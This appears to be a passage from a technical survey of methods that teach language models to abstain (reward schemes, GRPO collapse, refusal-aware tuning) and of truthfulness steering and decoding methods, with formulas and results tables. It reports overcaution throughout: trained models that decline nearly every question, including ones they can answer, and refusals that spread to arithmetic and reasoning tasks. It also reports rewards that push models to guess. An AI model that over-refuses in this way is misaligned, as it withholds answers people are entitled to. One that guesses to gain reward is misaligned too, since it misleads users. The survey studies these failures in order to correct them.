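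These errors also vary with the subject's popularity. Cheang and colleagues sorted the subjects into three groups by monthly Wikipedia page views. Associated hallucinations rose from 1% of replies in the least popular group to 14% in the most popular, while unassociated ones fell from 94% to 34%. Refusal-aware tuning therefore works best on obscure subjects, where the model knows little and has few right answers to lose, and worst on well-known ones, which people are more likely to ask about.

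## Rewarding abstention in reinforcement learning

The "I don't know" labels in refusal-aware tuning can go out of date as the model changes. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem because a grader scores the replies the model generates during training, and each update makes high-scoring replies more likely. The developer only has to choose how to score "I don't know" relative to a right answer and a wrong one. But that choice doesn't determine how often the trained model abstains, and some runs produce a model that declines every question or never declines any.

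### When answering pays

A common scheme gives +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and $-\lambda$ for a wrong answer. If the model has a chance $p$ of being right, answering earns $p - \lambda(1-p)$ on average. Abstaining earns 0, so answering pays when

$$p - \lambda(1-p) > 0, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}.$$

The threshold is 0.5 for $\lambda = 1$, 0.75 for $\lambda = 3$ and 0.9 for $\lambda = 9$. At $\lambda = 0$ the threshold is zero, so any guess is worth making. In the earlier example of 100 questions, a model trained with $\lambda = 3$ would score best by answering only the 40 questions it has a 90% chance of getting right.

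This is what a model would do if it knew its own chances and maximized its reward. Training moves a model towards that policy in small steps, usually with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes a group of $G$ replies to the same question, and each reply $i$ with reward $r_i$ gets an advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)},$$

where the mean and standard deviation cover the whole group. Replies with a positive advantage become more likely and replies with a negative one less likely. If every reply in a group earns the same reward, the model learns nothing from that question.

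### Two ways training can collapse

A model can stop declining to answer altogether when training rewards only right answers, because "I don't know" then earns no more than a wrong answer. In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B this way on Natural Questions. Abstention dropped to zero early in training, and the share of right answers then climbed steadily. The original model got 38.7% of questions right and 55.3% wrong, and declined 6.0%, while the trained model got 56.3% right and 43.7% wrong.

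This collapse is hard to undo. When Gao and colleagues switched such a model to a reward that favours abstention, it still answered every question, because it never produced an "I don't know" for training to reinforce. Penalising errors more heavily may not help either. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) use an equivalent reward of $1-\tau$ for a right answer, $-\tau$ for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, which puts the threshold at $\tau$. They point out that if every reply in a group is an answer, raising $\tau$ lowers all the rewards equally and leaves the advantages unchanged.

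A model can also collapse in the opposite direction, declining every question, when abstaining earns more than a wrong answer. In Gao and colleagues' training curves, with rewards of +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, abstention rose sharply early in training while right answers fell. With batches of 64, the model soon declined every question, so all its replies earned 0 and learning stopped. The researchers attribute this to groups that contain only wrong answers and abstentions, which were the most common of the groups that affect abstention. These groups push the model towards abstaining before it has had time to get better at answering.

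Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, give a mathematical account. Let $s$ be the probability that the model answers at all, and let a number $v$ control it through $s = 1/(1+e^{-v})$. For a question with average reward $m = p - \lambda(1-p)$ when answered, the training force on $v$ is

$$s(1-s)\,m \;-\; \beta\, s(1-s)\,(v - v_0).$$

The first term comes from the reward. The second comes from a penalty of strength $\beta$, which developers add to keep the model close to its original state $v_0$. Both terms contain $s(1-s)$, which is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.001 when it answers once in a thousand times. So the penalty barely pulls the model back once it has almost stopped answering.

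This alone wouldn't make a model decline questions it knows the answers to. If each question had its own $v$, training would raise it for easy questions and lower it for hard ones, and the researchers prove that such a model doesn't collapse. But a real model uses much of the same machinery to decide whether to answer different questions. If answering everything loses points on average, the losses on hard questions can make the model less likely to answer easy ones too.

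Average reward can rise while a model learns to decline every question. With $\lambda = 3$, a model that answers everything and is right half the time averages −1 per question, and one that declines everything averages 0. A developer who watches only the average reward sees it rise from −1 and level off, much as in a successful run. A plot of coverage would show that the model had stopped answering.

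To test the account, Che and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mix of easy and hard questions chosen so that answering everything would lose points. On 500 held-out easy questions, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps in all three runs. When forced to answer these questions, the model was still right 94% to 97% of the time, so almost all of its abstentions were on questions it could have answered correctly. In a comparison run, the researchers removed the reward signal from the hard questions only, and the median stayed at 1.000.

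A single run with a 7B model collapsed just as fast, stayed collapsed for about 6,000 steps, and then recovered on most of the easy questions. The set-up was artificial, since the model had to choose between a designated answer token and a refusal token before writing anything else. The researchers have not tested free-form refusals.

They also found that GRPO can cancel the effect of the penalty $\lambda$ the developer chose. When a model has nearly stopped answering, a group may contain one answer and $G-1$ abstentions. Dividing by the standard deviation then gives that answer an advantage of $+\sqrt{G-1}$ if it is right and $-\sqrt{G-1}$ if it is wrong, whatever the value of $\lambda$, so the effective threshold is 50%. With $\lambda = 9$, the intended threshold is 90%, but the model would be trained to answer questions it has a 60% chance of getting right.

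### Models trained at different penalties

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, trained a separate model for each value of $\lambda$, a method they call Reinforced Hesitation. They had first tried telling 11 then-leading models the penalty for a wrong answer. The models typically declined fewer than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong, and raising the stated penalty from 1 to 100 made little difference.

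The main experiment trained Qwen3-1.7B on logic puzzles, two thirds of them easy and one third hard. At $\lambda = 0$ the model solved about 84% and got nearly all the rest wrong. At $\lambda = 1$ it solved 77.5% and declined 19.5%, which leaves about 3% wrong or badly formatted. Declining that many puzzles at random would have lowered the $\lambda = 0$ model's solve rate by about 16 points. The actual drop was 6.5 points, which suggests that the model chose fairly well which puzzles to decline.

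The $\lambda = 10$ model was right on more than 99% of the puzzles it attempted, but it declined over 95% of the hard ones. The $\lambda = 0$ model must have solved at least half of the hard puzzles, since the easy ones can't account for all of its 84% accuracy. Declining them isn't necessarily a mistake, because the threshold for answering at $\lambda = 10$ is 0.91, and a puzzle the model solves three times in four falls below it. At $\lambda = 20$ the model declined everything.

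The $\lambda = 10$ run nearly ended the same way. Around step 80 the model declined 97% of the easy puzzles, but by step 300 this had fallen to 10%. Mohamadi and colleagues take the recovery as evidence that the model was learning when to abstain and hadn't lost ability. That seems right, but a developer who had stopped training at step 80 would have released a nearly useless model. The $\lambda = 20$ model might also have recovered with more training, given the late recovery in Che's 7B run.

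The researchers repeated the experiment with Qwen3.5-4B on difficult problems from MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions. The table shows percentages of all problems. The last column is 100% minus the right and wrong answers, except at $\lambda = 10$, where the researchers reported the declines and the right answers are calculated by subtraction.

| $\lambda$ | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Declined |
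|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 88.6 | 11.4 | about 0 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 87.6 | 6.3 | 6.1 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 62.9 | 2.8 | 34.4 |

Raising $\lambda$ from 0 to 1 reduced right answers by one point and wrong answers by five. Raising it from 1 to 10 reduced right answers by another 24.7 points and wrong answers by only 3.5, so about seven right answers were lost for each error avoided. A developer for whom an error is ten times as bad as a right answer is good should still accept that trade, but for anyone else it is a large loss of useful answers.

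The puzzle results also suggest that many abstentions are temporary. When the researchers asked the $\lambda = 1$ model again each time it declined, up to 64 attempts in all, right answers rose from 77.5% to 92.5%, wrong answers rose to about 7%, and declines fell to 0.5%. The model decides whether to answer after working through the puzzle, so a decline may only mean that one line of reasoning failed.

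A developer might prefer one model that adjusts to a penalty stated in the prompt. Mohamadi and colleagues trained such a model on MATH with a range of penalties. Its abstention rate varied by only 8 percentage points between the lowest and highest penalties, compared with 34 points across the separately trained models.

### The cost of a three-way reward

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) used the same reward with $\lambda$ fixed at 1. They trained on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested on CRAG and three other question sets, with and without retrieved documents. They also trained a control model with a reward of +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over the four sets. The declined columns are what remains after subtracting right and wrong answers.

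| Model | Right, no documents | Wrong | Declined | Right, with documents | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 32.1 | 53.1 | 14.8 | 37.7 | 54.1 | 8.2 |
| Control | 36.7 | 63.3 | 0.0 | 52.2 | 47.7 | 0.1 |
| TruthRL | 31.0 | 20.5 | 48.5 | 44.4 | 18.8 | 36.8 |

With documents, TruthRL gives 6.7 points more right answers than the original model, which the paper presents as a gain in accuracy. The control, trained for accuracy alone, gained 14.5 points. Relative to the control, rewarding abstention therefore lowered right answers by 7.8 points and wrong answers by 28.9. If the control had declined questions at random at the same rate, it would have lost about 19 points of right answers, so TruthRL's choice of what to decline was good, but the comparison with the original model hides the 7.8-point loss.

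Wei and colleagues also varied what abstaining earned. If it earns $a$ and a wrong answer earns −1, answering pays when $2p - 1 > a$, so the threshold is $(1+a)/2$. On CRAG with documents, the results moved roughly as this predicts:

- With $a = -0.5$ (threshold 0.25), the model got 57.7% right and 26.9% wrong.
- With $a = 0$ (threshold 0.5), it got 56.6% right and 19.4% wrong.
- With $a = 0.5$ (threshold 0.75), it got 50.5% right and 15.8% wrong.

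Reinforcement learning also prevented refusals from spreading to mathematics. After training on CRAG, a refusal-tuned Llama declined 91.3% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic questions, and solved 2.4%. The model trained with TruthRL declined 2.7% and solved 84.6%, slightly more than the original model's 83.0%.

That protection isn't reliable. Gao and colleagues trained the same Llama model with the same three-way reward on Natural Questions. Its performance held up on GSM8K, but on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, it declined 28.1% of questions and its share of right answers fell from 64.3% to 53.4%. On Natural Questions, it attempted only 46.4% of questions, whereas Wei's model attempted 74.7% without documents. The reward sets the threshold for answering at 0.5 in both cases, so the difference must come from the training data and other details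 of the set-up. Coverage therefore can't be predicted from the reward alone.

### Adjusting the reward to the question

Gao and colleagues designed KARL to keep more right answers by making the reward for each reply depend on the others in its group. A question counts as known if at least one reply in the group is right. For a known question, a right answer earns +1, and both wrong answers and abstentions earn −1. For an unknown question, abstaining earns +1 and a wrong answer −1. Questions are reclassified throughout training.

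One can work out roughly when abstaining pays. Suppose $k$ other replies in the group attempt the question, each with a chance $p$ of being right. Answering earns $2p - 1$ on average. Abstaining earns +1 if all $k$ attempts fail and −1 otherwise, which averages $2(1-p)^k - 1$. So abstaining pays when

$$(1-p)^k > p.$$

With seven other attempts, abstaining has the higher expected reward only when $p$, the chance of answering correctly, is below about 0.2, so the reward favours trying even fairly hard questions. The threshold rises to 0.5 with one other attempt, and if there are no other attempts, abstaining always has the higher expected reward. (These figures leave out GRPO's rescaling.) The reward therefore favours abstaining more strongly as the model abstains more often, so the design doesn't by itself remove the risk of collapse.

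KARL deals with this by training in two stages. In the first, it rewards only right answers on half the questions, which keeps the model answering. In the second, it uses the reward above for all questions. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B on Natural Questions, including versions that leave out part of the method.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 38.7 | 55.3 | 6.0 |
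| Right answers only (control) | 56.3 | 43.7 | 0.0 |
| Three-way reward, as in TruthRL | 34.9 | 11.5 | 53.6 |
| KARL | 42.7 | 16.7 | 40.6 |
| KARL, first stage only | 50.6 | 31.4 | 18.0 |
| KARL's reward from the start | 36.0 | 14.0 | 50.0 |

The paper emphasizes that KARL reduced errors by 38.6 points while raising right answers by 4.0. Compared with the control, though, KARL lost 13.6 points of right answers, while the three-way reward lost 21.4. KARL's smaller loss is only partly due to declining less often. If the control had declined at random at KARL's rate, its right answers would have fallen by about 23 points, so KARL lost roughly 60% as many as random declining would. The three-way reward lost about 70% as many as random declining at its own rate would.

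*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes a smaller change. It estimates $\hat p$, the share of attempted answers in a group that are right, and adds $1 - 2\hat p$ to the advantage of each abstention. This is meant to avoid a fixed threshold of 0.5, but if the reward is $1 - 2p$ for abstaining and $2p - 1$ for answering, abstaining is still better only when $p$ is below 0.5. The change strengthens the incentive on either side of the threshold without moving it. In a single training run, the method beat TruthRL on 17 of 31 test sets at recognizing when to abstain, and average accuracy was almost unchanged (72.6% against 72.7%).

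### Penalizing "I don't know" on answerable questions

Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, want a model to decline questions that have no answer and explain what is missing, for example that a problem never defines one of its variables. About 70% of their reinforcement-learning questions were answerable, and the reward depended on the type of question:

| Reply | Answerable question | Unanswerable question |
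|---|---|---|
| Right answer | +1 | not possible |
| Wrong or invented answer | 0 | 0 |
| "I don't know", correct explanation | −1 | +1 |
| "I don't know", no correct explanation | −1 | +0.3 |

On an answerable question, a wrong answer loses no points, while an honest "I don't know" loses one. Every correctly formatted reply also earns a point, which doesn't affect the comparison.

If the model is sure that a question has an answer, guessing is always better than abstaining, because even a guess with no chance of being right earns 0, while abstaining earns −1. Rewarding only right answers at least scores an error and an abstention equally, whereas this reward scores the error higher.

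The model can't always tell which type of question it faces. Let $u$ be the probability that the question is unanswerable, $q$ the chance of a right answer if it is answerable, and $e$ the chance of a correct explanation if it isn't. Answering earns $(1-u)q$ on average, and abstaining earns $u(0.3 + 0.7e) - (1-u)$. Abstaining pays when

$$u > \frac{1+q}{1.3 + q + 0.7e}.$$

The trained model's explanations were correct about 81% of the time when it declined an unanswerable question. With that value of $e$, the threshold for $u$ rises from about 0.54 when the model has no idea of the answer to 0.70 when it is certain to answer correctly if an answer exists. The decision therefore depends mainly on whether the question looks unanswerable, and much less on whether the model knows the answer.

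The results show some of the expected guessing. Liang and colleagues trained versions of Qwen2.5-3B with different penalties for declining an answerable question, and trained one version without any unanswerable questions. The "wrong" column is the remainder after subtracting right answers and declines.

| Version | Answerable: right | Wrong | Declined | Unanswerable: declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
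| Original model | 48.8 | 32.4 | 18.8 | 9.4 |
| No unanswerable questions | 67.5 | 32.0 | 0.5 | 4.4 |
| No penalty | 46.1 | 17.7 | 36.2 | 82.4 |
| Penalty of 0.5 | 57.1 | 20.1 | 22.8 | 63.9 |
| Penalty of 1 (Abstain-R1) | 57.2 | 22.4 | 20.4 | 68.1 |

Some penalty clearly helps. Without one, the model declined over a third of answerable questions. A penalty of 0.5 raised right answers by 11 points and wrong answers by 2.4 points. Doubling the penalty raised right answers by only 0.1 points more and wrong answers by another 2.3, so nearly all the extra attempts failed. The paper calls the doubling an improvement because accuracy rose slightly and wrongful declines fell.

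Despite the incentive to guess, Abstain-R1 made fewer errors on answerable questions than the original model, probably because training on unanswerable ones made it much more likely to decline. Compared with the version trained without unanswerable questions, which is the closest thing to a control, it declined 20 percentage points more of the answerable questions and answered 10 points fewer correctly. Declining the extra questions at random would have lost about 13 points of correct answers. Abstain-R1 is therefore good at detecting missing information but poor at choosing which answerable questions to decline, as one would expect from its reward.

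### Whether the model itself must learn to abstain

The alternative is to train the model only to answer well and use a separate step to select which answers to show. Two studies from October 2026 compare this with training the model to abstain.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, compare methods at the same coverage, so that a model can't look better just by declining more. They split the error rate among attempted answers, $r$, at coverage $c$ into

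$$r = \frac{r_0}{c} - G_{\text{ans}} - \frac{1-c}{c}\,G_{\text{dis}}.$$

Here $r_0$ is the original model's error rate when it answers everything. $G_{\text{ans}}$ is the number of wrong answers that training corrected, minus the number of right answers it made wrong, divided by the number of questions attempted. $G_{\text{dis}}$ is the share of declined questions that the original model would have got wrong, so $1 - G_{\text{dis}}$ is the share it would have got right.

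Across three models and three sets of factual questions, $G_{\text{dis}}$ averaged 84.3% for TruthRL. Filtering the untrained models' answers by semantic entropy, a measure of how much the meaning varies across several sampled answers, gave a $G_{\text{dis}}$ of 84.6%. In both cases about one decline in six withheld a right answer, so TruthRL was no better at choosing what to decline. Its error rate was lower because training had taught it to answer more questions correctly ($G_{\text{ans}}$ averaged 5.1%).

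Zhang and colleagues trained models for accuracy alone, then filtered their answers using a probe of the trained model's internal state. At matched coverage, this approach had an average error rate 1.5 points below TruthRL's and did better in 17 of 27 comparisons. The whole advantage came from Qwen3-8B, where it was 5 points, while TruthRL did slightly better on the other two models. The evidence suggests that the two approaches are about equally accurate.

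The filter and the abstention reward differ more in how easily a developer can adjust them. Moving the filter's cut-off changes coverage without retraining. When the researchers retrained TruthRL with abstention rewards of −0.5, 0 and +0.5, its coverage varied by less than 5 points in eight of nine settings, although the threshold for answering should have risen from 0.25 to 0.75. Coverage in Wei's own runs with the same three rewards varied by 18 points, so the reward sometimes controls coverage, but not reliably.

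Training for accuracy often weakened the signals in a model's outputs that indicate whether an answer is right, especially in Llama-3.1-8B. The probe remained more reliable because the researchers refitted it after training. A developer who reuses an old confidence filter on a newly trained model could discard right answers without noticing.

Che and colleagues also recommend taking the decision whether to abstain out of training, to prevent collapse. In their version, the model always answers and gives a confidence $c$. Its reward is $\alpha + 1 - (1-c)^2$ if the answer is right and $1 - c^2$ if it is wrong. The bonus $\alpha$ has to exceed 1. Without a bonus, a model whose confidence matches its success rate $q$ receives an average reward of $1 - q(1-q)$, which increases as $q$ falls below 0.5. Training would then reward the model for getting worse at hard questions, as long as its confidence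 fell to match.

Terven and colleagues tested filters against trained abstention in Qwen3-14B. They trained four versions of the model to abstain, using 504 TriviaQA questions and a confidence threshold stated in the prompt. They compared these with two filters on the original model's answers:

- The calibrated filter asks the model whether its own answer is true, and converts the result into a probability using 500 further questions.
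- The learned selector is a copy of the model that they trained to recognize right answers from 8,000 examples.

They tested each method at thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85. In the table, "score" is the average reward per question at those thresholds. A model that declined every question would score 0.

| Method | TriviaQA: answered | Wrong among answers | Score | Natural Questions: answered | Wrong among answers | Score |
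|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best trained version | 27.6% | 22.1% | +0.0091 | 10.0% | 48.5% | −0.0225 |
| Calibrated filter | 20.2% | 23.0% | +0.0242 | 10.7% | 63.6% | −0.0308 |
| Learned selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | +0.0425 | 9.5% | 43.0% | −0.0120 |

On TriviaQA, the best trained version answered more questions than the calibrated filter, with a slightly lower error rate, but scored lower because it hardly responded to the threshold. Its coverage fell by only 2 points as the threshold rose from 0.65 to 0.85, while the filter's fell from 40.2% to 0.1%. Answering with a 22% error rate raises the score at the lower threshold but lowers it at the higher one.

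This isn't strong evidence against reinforcement learning, because the training sets were small and the differences between the trained versions changed direction from one run to the next. The learned selector's advantage over the calibrated filter was more consistent, appearing in all three of its runs.

None of the methods transferred well to Natural Questions, which was not used for training or calibration. All of them scored below 0, so declining every question would have been better. The selector still separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.787 compared with 0.852 on TriviaQA, but its probabilities were too high. At a threshold of 0.65, 45.7% of the answers it released were wrong, although that threshold should have kept the share to at most 35%.

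Some of the answers counted as errors may have been correct. The automatic grader accepted only answers that matched a reference after minor clean-up. In an audit of 150 replies, Terven and colleagues found 40 correct answers that the grader had marked wrong and none that it had wrongly accepted. They picked the replies to cover different cases, so the audit doesn't give an overall error rate. A single reviewer checked the labels, which ChatGPT had proposed. With the corrections, the selector's advantage on TriviaQA barely changed. Its score on Natural Questions rose to −0.0040, so close to zero that it is no longer clear whether the selector did worse than declining every question.

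Strict grading can also cause over-abstention if developers use it to calculate the reward. If the grader rejects a share $\rho$ of right answers, an answer with probability $p$ of being right is rewarded with probability only $p(1-\rho)$, so answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when $p > \tau/(1-\rho)$. With a threshold of $\tau = 0.85$ and a grader that rejects one right answer in ten, the model would need to be about 94% sure before answering.

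## Steering activations and changing decoding to make answers more truthful

Steering and altered decoding change a model's computation while it generates text and, unlike abstention training, leave its weights unchanged. The developer can usually adjust the change with a single number. Most of these methods aim to bring out true answers that the model already has, but they also change how often it abstains and how it treats information in the prompt. Some also affect behaviour unrelated to facts.

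### Finding a direction and adding it

At each layer, a language model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, called an activation, which can be pictured as a point in space. If the activations for true and false statements tend to fall in different regions, the direction from the false region to the true one is associated with truth.

Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff*, describe a common way to find such a direction, called difference in means. The developer collects positive examples $D^+$, which show the wanted behaviour, and negative examples $D^-$, which show the opposite. The developer then runs the model on both sets, records the activation $h$ at a chosen layer and position, and subtracts one average from the other:

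$$\mathbf{w} = \frac{1}{|D^+|}\sum_{i \in D^+} h_i - \frac{1}{|D^-|}\sum_{j \in D^-} h_j, \qquad h \leftarrow h + \alpha\,\mathbf{w}.$$

The second expression is the steering step, and $\alpha$ sets its strength. The direction can also be the weights of a linear probe trained to tell the two sets apart.

The subtraction captures every average difference between the two sets, including accidental ones. If hedging or declining to answer is more common in the true examples, the vector will push the model towards that too. Even perfectly matched examples may not prevent side effects. In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) hypothesise that models pack many concepts into a limited number of dimensions, so pushing along one concept's direction also shifts others. Their experiments did not test this.

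### Inference-Time Intervention

*Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) presented an early version of truthfulness steering. The researchers used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, each with several true and false answers. They fed 5,918 question-and-answer pairs to LLaMA-7B and recorded the output of every attention head, a small component that moves information between words. They then trained a probe on each head's output to tell true answers from false ones. Many probes did no better than chance, but the best reached 83.3% accuracy.

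The method steers only the heads with the most accurate probes. If $z$ is the output that one of these heads normally computes, the method replaces it with

$$z' = z + \alpha\,s\,\mathbf{d}.$$

The layer then adds the shifted output to the model's running state as usual. The direction $\mathbf{d}$ points from the head's average false activation to its average true one. Because $s$ is the standard deviation of the head's activations along that direction, $\alpha$ is the size of the shift in standard deviations. The researchers settled on 48 heads and $\alpha = 15$.

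The table shows the effect on TruthfulQA for LLaMA-7B and two models fine-tuned from it to follow instructions. The informative columns give the paper's combined score divided by its truthfulness score.

| Model | Truthful, before | Truthful, after | Informative, before | Informative, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 31.6% | 49.1% | 96.5% | 88.6% |
| Alpaca | 32.7% | 66.6% | 99.4% | 97.7% |
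| Vicuna | 55.6% | 88.6% | 92.6% | 83.5% |

TruthfulQA counts "I have no comment" as a truthful reply, so a model can raise its score by abstaining. Abstaining explains less than half of LLaMA's gain, since uninformative replies rose by about 8 points while truthful ones rose by 17.5. The increase in abstaining may come partly from the examples, because "I have no comment" is the reference answer to some of the questions.

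Steering made LLaMA less informative, but when the researchers instead put solved examples from the same 5% of questions into its prompt, its truthfulness reached 49.5% with no measurable loss of informativeness.

Steering also made the models worse at predicting ordinary web text. Vicuna's cross-entropy, a measure of prediction error, rose from 2.63 to 3.36, which means the model gave the actual next piece of text roughly half the probability it had before, on a geometric average. Random directions at a similar strength barely changed LLaMA's predictions, so the harm probably comes from this particular direction rather than from disturbing the activations in general.

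Li and colleagues steered the model with the direction learned from TruthfulQA and found small gains on Natural Questions, TriviaQA and MMLU. The model chose among fixed answers in all three tests, so the results can't show whether steering made it abstain on questions whose answers it knew.

*HACK* (2025) counts lost answers more directly. Steering corrected some errors where the model had the relevant knowledge, but did not help where the knowledge was missing. It also lowered accuracy on questions the model had been getting right by up to 7%. At that maximum, a model that is right on 60 of 100 questions would lose about four right answers, so steering would have to correct more than four errors to raise overall accuracy. These losses came from the mildest configuration, which steered the model's attention heads. Steering its whole running state instead lost enough right answers to cancel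 the benefit.

### TruthX

Li and colleagues edited only a few attention heads to avoid disturbing the rest of the model. *TruthX* (Zhang, Yu and Feng, 2024) also edits the feed-forward layers, where many researchers think models store facts. It uses an auto-encoder, a small network trained to compress an activation and then reconstruct it. The compressed version has two parts, one for meaning and one for truthfulness. The developer finds a direction from false to true within the truthfulness part, shifts the compressed activation along it, and converts the result back into an activation in the model. The aim is to change whether a reply is true without changing what it is about.

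*TruthX* raised TruthfulQA scores by an average of 20% across 13 models, but the steering strength depends on the test. The sample commands for Llama-2-7B-Chat on ICTNLP's *TruthX* code page set it at 4.5 for multiple-choice questions and 1.0 for written answers. A multiple-choice test compares the probabilities of prewritten answers, so it wouldn't show whether the model can still write sensibly at 4.5.

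The same page compares the two models' replies to a question about which UFO report later proved to involve aliens. The unedited model claimed that a few sightings were genuine and described five famous cases. The edited model replied that there was no widely accepted scientific evidence "that involves aliens or any other living organisms". This reply avoids the false claim, but it describes no cases and is slightly garbled.

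### Contrasting late and early layers

Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *DoLa*, change how the model picks its next word. A model normally turns only its final layer's activation into word probabilities. DoLa applies the same output step to earlier layers and favours words whose probability has grown along the way. Let $q_N(x)$ be the final layer's probability for word $x$ and $q_M(x)$ the earlier layer's. The score is

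$$F(x) = \begin{cases} \log \dfrac{q_N(x)}{q_M(x)} & \text{if } q_N(x) \ge 0.1 \max_w q_N(w), \\[2mm] -\infty & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

and a softmax turns the scores back into probabilities. For each word, DoLa picks the earlier layer $M$ whose predictions differ most from the final layer's. The cut-off at a tenth of the top probability stops the method from promoting absurd words that happened to grow from almost nothing.

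In the paper's example, "Seattle" has a similar probability at every layer, while the correct answer, "Olympia", gains probability in the later ones. If the final layer gives Seattle 0.4 and Olympia 0.3, and the earlier layer gave them 0.4 and 0.05, the ratios of final to earlier probability are 1 and 6. Between these two words, DoLa then gives Olympia a probability of 86%. But the formula favors words that gain probability whether or not they are true, so it would penalize a right answer that was already likely at the earlier layer.

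Chuang and colleagues compared DoLa with an older method, contrastive decoding, which subtracts the predictions of a smaller model instead of those of an earlier layer. The table gives percentages of replies on TruthfulQA and accuracy on GSM8K, the set of school arithmetic problems. The false column is 100% minus the truthful percentage. The measures overlap, so the rows don't add up to 100%.

| Model and decoding | False | True and informative | Abstained | GSM8K |
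|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-33B, ordinary | 37.5 | 31.7 | 38.1 | 33.8 |
| LLaMA-33B, DoLa | 43.6 | 49.1 | 8.2 | 35.5 |
| LLaMA-33B, smaller model | 18.5 | 36.7 | 62.7 | 28.4 |
| LLaMA-65B, ordinary | 49.8 | 34.8 | 19.1 | 51.2 |
| LLaMA-65B, DoLa | 45.7 | 49.2 | 4.8 | 54.0 |
| LLaMA-65B, smaller model | 25.0 | 43.4 | 44.6 | 44.0 |

DoLa made these models abstain much less. For LLaMA-33B, the extra attempts produced many more useful answers but also raised false replies by 6 points, even though DoLa is meant to reduce hallucination. Subtracting a smaller model cut false replies by about half and raised abstention by about 25 points in both models. It also lowered arithmetic scores by 5 to 7 points, perhaps because the subtraction removes some of the skill that the small and large models share.

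DoLa can also increase abstention. *Is Factuality Enhancement a Free Lunch For LLMs* (Bi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested it on Llama-2-13B-Chat with FActScore, which checks the individual claims in long answers. The share of correct claims rose from 52.5% to 59.8%, but the share of prompts the model answered fell from 77.0% to 55.8%. Some of the gain may come from the model skipping harder prompts.

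Chuang and colleagues also found that DoLa sometimes repeated earlier sentences, especially during long step-by-step reasoning, so they added a repetition penalty.

### When the prompt contradicts the model's memory

Truthfulness methods are meant to make a model rely more on what it learned in training. That can be a problem when the prompt contains newer information, such as a retrieved document or a correction from the user.

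To test this, Bi and colleagues put altered facts into the prompt and asked questions that took several steps to answer. One prompt includes the statements that Stan Lee created the wrestling programme WWE Velocity and that the official language of the United States is German. The model must then name the official language of the country where the spouse of WWE Velocity's creator is a citizen, and the expected answer is German. The table shows results for Llama-2-7B-Chat with ten worked examples in the prompt. ICD is a form of contrastive decoding that subtracts the predictions of a model deliberately trained to hallucinate.

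| Method | TruthfulQA, multiple choice | Correct claims in long answers | Used altered facts | Used altered facts, with step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.6 | 63.8 | 81.3 | 82.5 |
| DoLa | 32.9 | 61.3 | 66.5 | 62.5 |
| ICD | 46.3 | 66.3 | 64.9 | 60.5 |
| Inference-Time Intervention | 37.0 | 62.4 | 67.5 | 65.7 |
| TruthX | 54.2 | 65.3 | 32.7 | 26.5 |

Every method made the model much less likely to use the altered facts. TruthX had the largest gain on TruthfulQA and by far the largest drop in use of the altered facts. DoLa and Inference-Time Intervention, however, lost about 14 points without improving either factual measure in the table, though DoLa did improve on a second TruthfulQA score that takes all the true and false options into account. Reasoning step by step helped the unmodified model slightly and hurt the other four, possibly because it gave them more chances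 to recall the original fact.

A model that still answers that Americans mainly speak English is being truthful in the ordinary sense, so this test partly penalizes the behaviour these methods are meant to produce. Some of the loss may also be general damage, since Bi and colleagues count replies in the wrong format as failures. But the word probabilities support their explanation. With the altered facts in the prompt, all the methods made words expressing the new fact less probable and words expressing the old one more probable. These methods don't distinguish false edits from genuine updates, so they probably make a model less likely to accept either.

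Goyal and Daumé steered in the opposite direction, towards the prompt. They built vectors from questions paired with a passage that contradicts what the model learned. To protect the model's memory, they included examples with no passage in which the model gave its original answer. They tested five steering methods on four models under three conditions. The table gives the share of expected answers for the difference-in-means method.

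| Condition | Llama-3.1-8B, before | After | Qwen-2.5-7B, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passage with an altered fact | 35% | 52% | 55% | 80% |
| No passage | 49% | 48% | 42% | 40% |
| Passage about something related but irrelevant | 46% | 25% | 25% | 4% |

When given no passage, the models answered about as well as before, so the protective examples seem to have worked. But irrelevant passages now misled them far more often. For example, a question about the 1994 college basketball champion came with a sentence about the 1996 champion. Accuracy with irrelevant passages fell by 10 to 25 points for every method and model, including some models whose accuracy was already low.

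Together, the two papers suggest that these vectors mostly set the model's general preference between its memory and the prompt. A developer can shift that preference either way, but doing so doesn't make the model better at judging which source to trust.

### Steering during training

Steering can also take place during fine-tuning. Researchers including Runjin Chen and Andy Arditi developed persona vectors, which are directions for character traits such as flattery or a tendency to hallucinate. A developer can subtract the hallucination vector while the finished model runs, or add it during fine-tuning and remove it afterwards. If the training data would teach the model to invent facts, the added vector already supplies that behaviour, so training should build less of it into the weights.

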